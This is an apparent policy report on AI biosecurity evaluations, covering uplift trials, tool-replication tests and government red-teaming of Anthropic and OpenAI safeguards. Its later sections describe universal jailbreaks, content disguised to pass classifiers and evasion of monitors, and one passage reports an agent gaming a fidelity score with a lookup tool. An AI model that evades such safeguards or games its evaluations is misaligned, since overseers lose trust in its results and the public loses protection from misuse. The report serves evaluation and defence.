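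They chose three tools. The first is a closed-source molecular design program, whose name they withheld as commercially sensitive. The second, ProteinMPNN, is public and proposes a protein sequence that will fold into a given shape. The third, RFdiffusion3, is also public but much more complex, and generates new protein structures. The table gives average fidelity for the first two.

| Agent | Molecule tool, abstract only | Molecule tool, full paper | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper |
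|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6% | 100.7% | 101.0% | 109.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8% | 99.5% | 82.1% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7% | 99.2% | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5% | 99.9% | 67.9% | 76.7% |

All four agents matched the molecule tool, and an abstract was enough to do so. Each attempt cost an average of about $13 for the molecule tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so this ability is already outside any company's control.

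None of the agents clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% on its best attempt, but nearly all the structures its tool produced lacked a feature common in natural proteins. GPT-5.6 Sol scored around 100% by building a tool that looked up known structures, which the researchers counted as failing the task.

A high fidelity score is limited evidence because it covers a single measure, and the agents could optimise for that measure in a way the original developers had no reason to. For the molecule tool, the measure was the share of generated molecules that were valid, not how useful they would be. The researchers also supplied the training data, which might be the hardest part to obtain for a tool that its developers want to keep closed. The agents may also have remembered the public tools from training, although copied code cannot explain the result for the molecule tool, because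 its code was never released.

The researchers advised tool developers to be more careful about what they publish. The molecule result suggests a limit to that advice, since even an abstract may give away too much if the tool is simple.

### Chemistry

Government institutes have published much less on chemistry than on biology, and nearly all of the chemistry results come from question-and-answer tests. In 2024, most of the five unnamed models UK AISI tested did about as well as experts on its advanced chemistry questions. For the Trends Report, the institute used a larger set of more than 280 questions, covering experimental design, laboratory technique, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. Human experts scored 48%. UK AISI charted the models' results but described them in the text only as "quickly catching up".

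Models lead chemists by less than they lead biologists partly because the chemists scored higher on their questions. A model that scored 61% on both sets would be 60% above the biologists but only 27% above the chemists. UK AISI's figures therefore don't show that models know much less chemistry than biology. In troubleshooting, the "almost 90%" advantage that UK AISI highlighted was over the biology baseline of 44%. Chemists scored 38% on their troubleshooting questions.

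UK AISI and CAISI have published little about chemical capability beyond these questions. The published protocol tasks and the comparison of non-experts with and without a model were both biological. UK AISI did not state whether any of its wet-lab tasks involved chemistry. The public therefore has no government estimate of how much a model would help a non-expert plan or carry out a chemical procedure. The biology results cannot substitute for one, because someone making a chemical weapon would face different obstacles, such as obtaining controlled ingredients and surviving contact with the product.

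DualChem, a test that Scale AI made with CAISI, is the newest public evidence, and it is also a set of questions. The molecule-design tool in the ReproBAIT study is also related to chemistry, but the study tested whether agents can build software.

### What CAISI has published

CAISI's public reports on individual models since 2025 have dealt largely with Chinese open-weight systems. It evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. Both evaluations used general science tests, such as GPQA, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. CAISI reported a single score for the three subjects. CAISI and UK AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, which CAISI published, was about cyberattacks.

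CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published the same month, comes closest to a public biology result. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-level science problems, which is close to the American models GPT-5.5 (79.0%) and Claude Mythos Preview (83.0%). Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so only the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview is clear.

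CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. It used an AI grader to judge whether the model fully complied with each request, and also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models, and in more detail, but answered fewer than the other Chinese models. Well-known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

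The test measured compliance and detail, not accuracy. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions would therefore appear more dangerous than one that refuses, although the instructions might be useless to an attacker. CAISI also acknowledged that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals. Such a model's knowledge therefore matters more in the long run than its refusals, but CAISI published no score for knowledge of dangerous biology. It also did not publish a similar test for chemistry.

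OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states that CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's models for chemical and biological capability, among other things, for more than a year. The post gives no results from those evaluations. Its detailed account of CAISI's work is about security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. Apart from those in the joint report on o1, none of the chemical or biological results appear to be public.

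Little had changed by 2026. The administration announced testing agreements that May but did not disclose their details, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. NIST's news list from around that time included items on subjects such as government procurement and statistics for AI tests, but no chemical or biological capability results.

### Should the institutes publish more?

UK AISI withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. The case for this is strong when the tests are specific. An attacker could use a table of named models' scores on each step towards a weapon to decide which model to use, which of its answers to trust and where to look for other help. The questions alone could help an attacker by revealing which steps government experts consider difficult. If the questions were published, future models could also be trained on them.

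Secrecy also makes errors hard to find. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that public benchmarks usually come with example questions that outsiders can analyse. On one of these benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. This published baseline lets readers judge how hard the test is and what "better than an expert" means on it, whereas UK AISI's readers cannot check the quality of its questions.

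But UK AISI has withheld more than the argument about attackers can justify. It is hard to see how it would help anyone make a weapon to know how many people were in the protocol study, what share succeeded with the internet alone, how large the wet-lab studies were, or whether they had a comparison group. Active Site published such facts about its trial, and UK AISI and SecureBio published the score of every attempt at the two simpler tools in ReproBAIT while keeping one tool's identity secret. UK AISI could publish similar details about its novice studies without naming a model or describing a procedure. It says it hopes to release more of its work on how people use models in the laboratory.

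Model names are a harder case. UK AISI names models when it reports on their cyber capabilities, so it does not consider naming too dangerous in general. One reason to treat biology differently is that a company that learns of a new hacking ability can often patch its software, while the public has few comparable ways to protect itself against a pathogen. Naming the most helpful model would then benefit attackers more than defenders.

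Review by people with access could partly make up for the secrecy. In 2024 UK AISI said it was setting up an external panel to review its publications, alongside checks by its own research directors and government experts. Developers also see the detailed findings on their own models and can dispute them, but they have more reason to challenge a result that makes a model look dangerous than one that makes it look safe. A test that missed a real danger could therefore go uncorrected.

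## What did Los Alamos and OpenAI learn from novices in a real laboratory?

UK AISI gave few details of its wet-lab studies, but Los Alamos researchers reported the outcome for every volunteer in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT. More of the ChatGPT group succeeded at the first attempt, but the groups were far too small to show that ChatGPT was the reason, and the researchers learned more from watching what went wrong.

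### The plan of July 2024

When OpenAI and Los Alamos announced the study on 10 July 2024, they planned to test GPT-4o, which accepts images and speech as well as text, together with a real-time voice system that OpenAI had not yet released.

OpenAI (2024) wanted to test people at a laboratory bench because someone who can describe how to use an instrument may not be able to run a real sample through it. A camera could also help beginners who don't know the names of the equipment, because they could show the model their bench and ask what was wrong.

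OpenAI wrote that both experts and novices would take part in the test. Los Alamos National Laboratory mentioned only experts when it described the test, although it justified the study by the risk that AI might make it easier for non-experts to create a biological threat. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* reported that in the first experiment AI would help an unskilled person get *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin. Los Alamos published a nearly identical experiment 17 months later, but did not include most of the rest of the plan.

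| | Plan, July 2024 | Study, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o and an unreleased voice system | ChatGPT o1 |
| Means of communication | Text, voice and camera | Text |
| Participants | Experts and novices | Ten novices |
| Tasks | Possibly several, such as inserting DNA, growing cells and separating them | One three-day task |

### Why the design changed

In early runs, the volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video, audio and text. They generally found the combination distracting and ended up relying on the written instructions, although the researchers had expected untrained people to respond better to speech and video than to writing. Some complained that the model interrupted them with too many questions, some disliked its voice, and some struggled to position the camera to get a good view of the bench.

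The model's instructions also referred to parts that the equipment didn't have. They often included pressing a red button on machines without one, which the researchers came to call the "red-button" problem. The researchers reported that these errors caused substantial confusion. An experienced biologist would probably ignore such an instruction and look for the right control, but a novice can't easily tell whether the model is wrong or they are looking in the wrong place.

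For the final version, the researchers switched to o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers. Volunteers typed their questions, and the researchers encouraged them to use its "deep research" mode, which searches the web and writes a long report. The switch seemed to solve the problem of the imaginary buttons, but volunteers found many of o1's answers too detailed, and reading them slowed the work.

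The new design gave the volunteers better help, but it no longer tested vision and voice, which had made the original plan distinctive. OpenAI had wanted to know whether they could make up for a novice's lack of experience. The researchers still expected both to be essential for an AI laboratory assistant, and they blamed some of the trouble on an interface less refined than those of OpenAI's public products. The failed early runs are therefore weak evidence about later models with cameras. The researchers gave no reason for leaving out the experts.

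### The three-day task

The volunteers had to make *E. coli* produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The researchers chose this task as a safe proxy for procedures that an attacker might need. They supplied the DNA, other materials and equipment, and the volunteers had to work out the procedure. Each volunteer worked separately, with an observer present.

On day one, the volunteers put the DNA into the bacteria and left them to grow overnight. On day two, they grew a larger batch from one colony and triggered production of the protein. On day three, they collected the cells so that staff could look for proinsulin with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass. Anyone who failed could try once more.

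| Result | ChatGPT o1 and the internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one, first attempt | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Passed day two, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Passed day three, first attempt | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Completed all three days, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Proinsulin confirmed, either attempt | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

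Day two was the main obstacle. Nine people reached it on the first attempt and five of them failed, but everyone who passed it finished.

The paper's text mentions one extra success in the internet group on second attempts, which would make two of five in total, but gives the total as three of five. The paper's record of each participant supports three, because it shows two people in that group finishing on their second attempt. The ChatGPT group's lead therefore shrank from two people to one. One of the two late finishers in the internet group resumed at day two, whereas both people in the ChatGPT group who tried again started from the beginning.

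One person in each group completed all three days of the procedure, but the mass spectrometer detected no proinsulin in their sample. If only confirmed proinsulin from a first attempt counts as success, the ChatGPT group had two successes and the internet group had one.

### How much can ten people show?

Four of the ten volunteers finished on the first attempt, three of them with ChatGPT. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, shows how easily chance could have produced that split. If ChatGPT made no difference, any four of the ten were equally likely to be the ones who finished. The probability that *k* of those four would be in the ChatGPT group is then:

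P(k) = C(5, k) × C(5, 4 − k) ÷ C(10, 4)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. There are 210 ways to choose four people from ten, and 50 of them put three in the ChatGPT group and one in the other. The two-sided test adds every split that is no more likely than the one observed:

p = (5 + 50 + 50 + 5) ÷ 210 ≈ 0.52

So chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about half the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. With five people in each group, that would have required a gap of at least four people, such as five successes against one. For the totals after two attempts, and for confirmed proinsulin, the p-value is 1, because the groups differed by only one person on each measure. That was the smallest gap possible, since the total number of successes was odd.

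The result also does not rule out that ChatGPT helped. Even if ChatGPT raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, a study would need roughly 25 to 30 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect.

Help from experts makes the comparison harder to interpret. When volunteers got stuck, an expert offered help, for example with writing another prompt, but tried not to reveal the next step. Volunteers also received brief guidance before a second attempt. Someone working alone on a weapon would not have this support. The internet group may also have needed more help, which would have hidden some of ChatGPT's effect, but the researchers did not report how much each person received.

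The researchers also thought the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, since volunteers without AI could mostly complete it. That was truer of the internet group's final total than of its first attempts, only one of which succeeded. The researchers suggested that future studies limit the time, leave out some of the materials or mislabel samples. These changes would leave more room for a model to help, but they could also exaggerate uplift if testers picked obstacles that a chatbot is particularly good at diagnosing.

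### Is statistical significance the wrong goal?

The Los Alamos researchers argued that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is hard to measure. They also wrote that officials and designers do not currently need such studies to produce a single go/no-go answer. Rather than simply repeat the study with more people, they would record how people use the model and what mistakes they make at each stage, and give those observations the same weight as success rates.

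The red-button problem is the researchers' best example. A success rate could have shown that volunteers did badly with the camera version of ChatGPT, but the researchers had to watch them to find out why. After watching them, the researchers also suggested a safeguard, that models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

But large differences between people are a reason to randomly assign more of them to groups, so that the differences tend to balance out. A study of mechanisms also needs enough participants to compare. If one volunteer gets past day two after reading an answer from o1, an observer cannot tell whether the answer was the reason without seeing how similar people manage without it. And developers do face yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a model with stronger filters.

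The researchers offered an alternative rule for choosing the number of participants:

people in the AI group ≈ 1 ÷ chance that an attacker gives up after a failure

An attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would make about 100 attempts on average, so under the rule, a study should include at least 100 people. The aim is to catch help that leads to success only about 1% of the time, but a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including even one such success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people, and testers would still need a comparison group to tell whether the model caused the success.

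The researchers' practical proposal is better than their argument against statistics. Since laboratory studies are too slow to repeat for every new model, they recommended one or more large studies, possibly run by a consortium, to identify exactly where models help people. Testers could then turn those points into automated tests for later models. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about randomised trials of AI and found practitioners working on related solutions, including shared libraries of standard tasks and test systems with recorded versions.

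### The trial with 153 novices

Active Site had already run a large study in the summer of 2025. A collaborator explained why in a post for METR, which measures what AI models can do. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it remained unclear whether a novice could use such answers to succeed in the laboratory (METR, 2026).

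*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test than the one at Los Alamos. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no protocols or technical help, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, so such filters cannot explain a poor result.

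The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling plasmids and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

Even with 153 participants, the trial by Hong and colleagues was too small. They had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, but the observed rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. This supports the Los Alamos researchers' warning that uplift studies will usually lack statistical power.

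The trial's other measures were more informative, however:

- **Cell culture.** 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier.
- **Progress.** The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- **Average effect.** After combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

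The Active Site trial therefore made a threefold average boost from mid-2025 models unlikely, but the models could still have given a moderate benefit or none. At Los Alamos, the first-attempt success rate was three times as high with ChatGPT as without it, but so few people took part that the true effect could be much smaller. The Active Site trial also combined two approaches that the Los Alamos researchers had treated as alternatives: testing for a difference between the groups and recording where people got stuck.

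Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how an experienced person handles the equipment. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, whereas UK AISI reported greater success among heavier users in its own wet-lab work. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so many may have missed help the models could have given.

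The result surprised subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the actual result and each other's forecasts.

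### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation for the trial's result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that biology works like an apprenticeship, in which people improve by failing repeatedly under an experienced mentor. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately takes practice.

But the models in the trial also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

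In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the plasmid task to examine how often this had happened (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Before the laboratory work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and choose a method for joining them. This required no manual skill, so a good model should have been able to help.

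The original trial had recorded 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having requested the right DNA. Only 12 of them made the correct plasmids, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks gave a different picture of people's final attempts:

| Stage | People in the AI group |
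|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Made the correct plasmids | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 chose the wrong DNA or the wrong method, and 17 chose correctly but failed in the laboratory. The success rate at the bench could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29), instead of the 21% implied by the original records. If everyone had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have made the plasmids.

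The figure of 25 is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and some who chose wrongly would have failed anyway. The table also covers only the AI group, so it does not show how often people with the internet alone made the same mistakes. But it does show that a lack of manual skill cannot explain all the failures.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift, which is plausible for steps such as choosing DNA. The Active Site result is therefore not reassuring about current models. It remains uncertain how much better the models' users would do at the bench, because 17 people failed even with the right DNA and method.

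Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that lack of laboratory experience is a poor defence because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. The Los Alamos study gives this some support. Seven of its ten newcomers completed a basic procedure within two attempts, although they had ready-made materials and expert help. More than half of the Active Site participants without AI also learned to grow human cells. But hardly anyone in that study, with or without AI, completed all three core tasks, so how much inexperience hinders an attacker depends heavily on the difficulty of the route they choose.

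### What came of the Los Alamos study?

Los Alamos paid for the work through its own research and development programme, and a fellowship also supported the lead author. OpenAI provided access to its models and technical assistance. OpenAI therefore had less financial influence over the study than if it had paid for it, but public money funded research on how to test a private company's product. By contrast, the Active Site trial received grants from two philanthropic funders and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI and other AI developers founded.

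In *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), Los Alamos National Laboratory described the study as preparation for safeguards, saying it would help companies and institutions build AI systems that are useful for biology and medicine while minimising the risk of harm. It also said the findings showed ways AI can improve novices' skills. The researchers were more careful in the paper published five months later, writing only that the results were "consistent with" uplift. In its summary, the laboratory also wrote that the volunteers were learning to purify insulin, whereas the task in the paper ended with a test for proinsulin.

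Neither account reports that OpenAI changed a model, added a filter or made a release decision because of the study. OpenAI's announcement came before the results, so these documents don't show whether the company later used the results in a risk assessment. The paper was published too late to inform the release of o1, the model tested in the study. By then, o1 had been public for a year and OpenAI had released GPT-5. OpenAI could have learned of the findings earlier, since its staff assisted the researchers.

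The researchers' most specific proposal for a safeguard, having models refuse to explain how to use laboratory equipment, would have serious drawbacks. It would inconvenience students and scientists, who ask the same questions as an attacker, and it would do little to stop someone who could find a manual or a video online. A developer might respond to the red-button problem by making the model's instructions more accurate. That would make the model a better laboratory assistant, but also more helpful to a novice with harmful intentions.

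## What changed when government teams tested the safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT?

Some government tests led to repairs, though Los Alamos did not report any change to ChatGPT after its study. On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described letting UK AISI and CAISI attack their safeguards. The testers found weaknesses in both products' safeguards, and one finding led Anthropic to redesign its system. UK AISI later reported that one leading model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. It is unclear how much government testing contributed to that improvement.

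### The layers of a biological safeguard

OpenAI uses several safeguards together. The model itself can refuse requests, classifiers run alongside it, and the company later looks for misuse and acts against the people responsible. Anthropic uses a similar combination.

**Refusal training** teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Users can sometimes word a request so that the model answers anyway, and OpenAI therefore tests this layer with the other protections switched off. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company attacked its newest flagship model with a fixed set of hostile prompts, some about biology. Half came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, which helped show whether Astra could resist unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it had flagged as potentially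 high risk.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution" of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic uses these rules to generate artificial examples, then trains two classifiers on them. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the model's answer as it appears. The output classifier stops many common universal jailbreaks, while the input classifier catches attempts to get around the output classifier. If a new threat emerges, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

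Most messages have nothing to do with weapons, so developers can save money by checking in stages instead of running a large classifier on every message. OpenAI's system starts with a fast classifier that determines only whether the content is about biology, according to a passage quoted in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). That paper describes a similar system, in which a more expensive classifier examines only the content that a cheaper check has flagged.

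Developers also look for suspicious patterns across many conversations and close the accounts responsible. They can spot a project that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces, but often only after the model has answered some of the questions.

Several layers protect much better than one only if they fail on different requests. Suppose refusal training lets through 1 harmful request in 10 and a classifier lets through 1 in 50. If the two failures are unrelated, the share that gets past both is:

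1/10 × 1/50 = 1/500

But the requests that get past the classifier may also get past refusal training. In the worst case, the two layers together would let through 1 in 50 requests, the same as the classifier alone. Testers therefore have to attack the whole system as well as its parts.

Classifiers also block legitimate work. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. When the classifier flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. This reduced these diversions by about 85% in its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional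 biology research.

### How Anthropic came to redesign its safeguard

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on protections narrowly aimed at preventing help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2024, both institutes had bypassed the safeguards on an earlier Claude model in most of their attempts. They tested several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers on models including Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, and continued testing after release.

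Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a relationship that began with consultations and became a continuing partnership. Anthropic gave the government testers:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet put into use;
- versions of Claude with every degree of protection, from none to the full set;
- documents on the safeguards' design, their known weaknesses and the specific requests they should block;
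- the classifiers' scores, as the testers worked.

The scores were particularly useful because testers could tell from them whether their last change had made a block more or less likely, while an ordinary user sees only whether a request was blocked. Testers could also check whether an answer obtained by a jailbreak was as good as one the unprotected versions gave. During critical phases the two sides were in daily contact.

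Some of the weaknesses the testers found let users mislead the classifiers about the content being checked, and Anthropic patched these. Others let users disguise harmful content so that it passed the classifiers, and Anthropic improved its detection of such content. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak attack into an effective universal jailbreak. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published its account.

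One universal jailbreak had a larger effect. Anthropic wrote that its discovery prompted the company to "fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture" to address the whole class of weakness. This is the strongest public evidence that government testing changed a safeguard against biological weapons, because Anthropic itself gives the finding as its reason.

Anthropic did not describe the new structure. Four months later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* presented a classifier that counters disguised content by evaluating each answer together with the conversation that led to it. That would address the kind of weakness the government testers had found. But Anthropic also had reports from its public bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws, so this does not prove that the government testers inspired the new design.

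Anthropic's account also credits the discoveries to "government red-teamers" without separating the two institutes' work, so readers cannot tell whether the British institute, the American one or both found the jailbreak that led to the redesign. It is still better evidence of a CAISI contribution in this area than anything in OpenAI's account.

### Three kinds of repair at OpenAI

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a repeated cycle in which UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built special test versions in response to the institute's findings.

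The British testers had access to helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. They could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, which helped them see why a monitor had missed something. OpenAI switched off selected protections so the testers could examine one part of the system at a time.

UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, others to correct how its systems enforced its policies, and others to train its classifiers further. OpenAI did not publish how many reports led to each kind of change, or whether any weaknesses remained unfixed.

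OpenAI reports that UK AISI used manual and automated methods to find a set of universal jailbreaks that worked against the monitoring system. OpenAI used them both to improve the monitors and to measure the improvement. UK AISI also found faults in the product's configuration that let harmful material go in or out without triggering moderation, so a better classifier would not have solved the problem. It found these faults by testing the complete product, which suggests that testing a model or a classifier alone can miss serious gaps.

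CAISI's best-documented discovery at OpenAI was a pair of computer-security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker take over the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws, but further work produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Because the flaws were unrelated to biology, this case is not evidence that CAISI improved ChatGPT's protection against biological misuse.

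### How far can the developers' accounts be trusted?

Both companies were describing their own products and had reason to present themselves as open to scrutiny. They chose which weaknesses to mention and gave no figures for how well their safeguards worked before and after the repairs.

UK AISI's own statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that the institute received in-depth access, but it adds little detail and refers readers to the companies' posts for the lessons. It says the work is meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers strengthen their systems. The statement makes it unlikely that the companies invented the collaboration or seriously misdescribed it, but it doesn't independently confirm each repair.

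OpenAI also reported that UK AISI considered the full moderation system substantially stronger than before. UK AISI is better placed to judge this than almost anyone outside the company. However, it had helped to improve the system it was assessing, and its partnerships with developers are voluntary, so it may have been reluctant to criticise a developer in public.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the institutes. OpenAI carried out more than 5,000 hours of other testing across three campaigns and also engaged biology specialists to attack its safeguards, so some of what UK AISI discovered would probably have come to light anyway. Anthropic argues that bounty programmes produce many varied reports, while specialist teams uncover subtler weaknesses. The redesign fits that argument, since one sophisticated jailbreak had revealed a structural problem in the system. The institutes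 may therefore have contributed more by uncovering a few weaknesses that were hard to find than by adding more tests.

Unlike a criminal, the testers could read the monitor's reasoning and ask OpenAI to stop banning their accounts. OpenAI wrote that some of the failures would be much harder to find without such help. A jailbreak found under these conditions is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary attacker could do. The fault can still be worth fixing, because an attacker with more time might eventually find it.

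Towards the end of the work, according to OpenAI, a universal attack on the whole system required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags while the testers were developing it. The company argued that a real attacker would therefore probably lose their account before succeeding. Simple arithmetic supports this. If monitors flagged only 2% of attempts, and each attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one flag in 200 attempts would be:

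1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

But a ban is much less useful if the attacker can return under another name. Anthropic banned one group of accounts in May 2026, and the operator regained access within days. OpenAI's argument is therefore more convincing when the attacker is a lone beginner than when it is an organisation with money and many accounts.

### How much harder did safeguards become to defeat?

UK AISI measured how long expert testers needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart, and published the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

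| | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Type of attack | Publicly known | New |
| Universal jailbreak found | Yes | Yes |

The later test took seven hours, 42 times as long as the first. UK AISI expected a beginner to take far longer to develop a similar attack. The need for a new attack may matter even more than the extra hours, because someone who couldn't invent one could no longer copy it from the internet.

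Yet seven hours is only about one working day for an expert. Better protection made universal jailbreaks harder to develop, but the institute had found them in every system it had tested. It wrote that the answers these jailbreaks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The comparison also covers only two systems, which UK AISI didn't name and which may have come from different developers. A gap of more than 40 times is probably too large to be explained by one tester's lucky guess, but it is not an industry average and does not measure how much real danger the safeguards prevented. UK AISI noted that a model's willingness to answer does not show whether the answer is correct or whether a novice could use it.

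AISI attributed the progress to extra layers of protection, including better refusal training and monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and to greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Developers built the layers, while the institute, company staff and other outsiders all searched for jailbreaks. When the UK government published the findings, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before systems came into wide use. This is a fair description of what the institute did, but the 40-fold figure does not measure how much the institute contributed to the progress.

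The improvement was also uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. The same model could be well protected against biological misuse but much less protected against other misuse, partly because developers design some monitors for only one subject. Even within a subject, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models were not reliably better protected. AISI compared models' scores on a general science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found an R² of 0.097, so the scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute concluded that the strength of a safeguard depended mostly on how much effort the developer put into it.

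Even with great effort, developers may be able to do little to safeguard open-weight models. Users can remove the refusals and switch off any monitor that comes with the model, and the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. UK AISI argued that strong safeguards on the best models could delay cheap, widespread misuse and give society time to prepare, though it did not expect them to prevent all misuse of a dangerous capability forever.

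### Newer tests of models from 2026

UK AISI's publication list up to late October 2026 contains no newer measurement of the effort needed to defeat biological safeguards. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours are therefore a less reliable measure of safety, because software could do more of the search for jailbreaks.

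During a safeguard test in UK AISI's cyber evaluation of GPT-5.5, testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying how well the final version worked, The Decoder reported. Without a second test, outsiders must rely on the developer's claim that a repair succeeded. The weekly cycle of 2025 had at least partly avoided this problem because UK AISI attacked each strengthened prototype again.

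In a more recent private test covering chemistry and biology, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, attacked four leading models with the same automated toolkit. It estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

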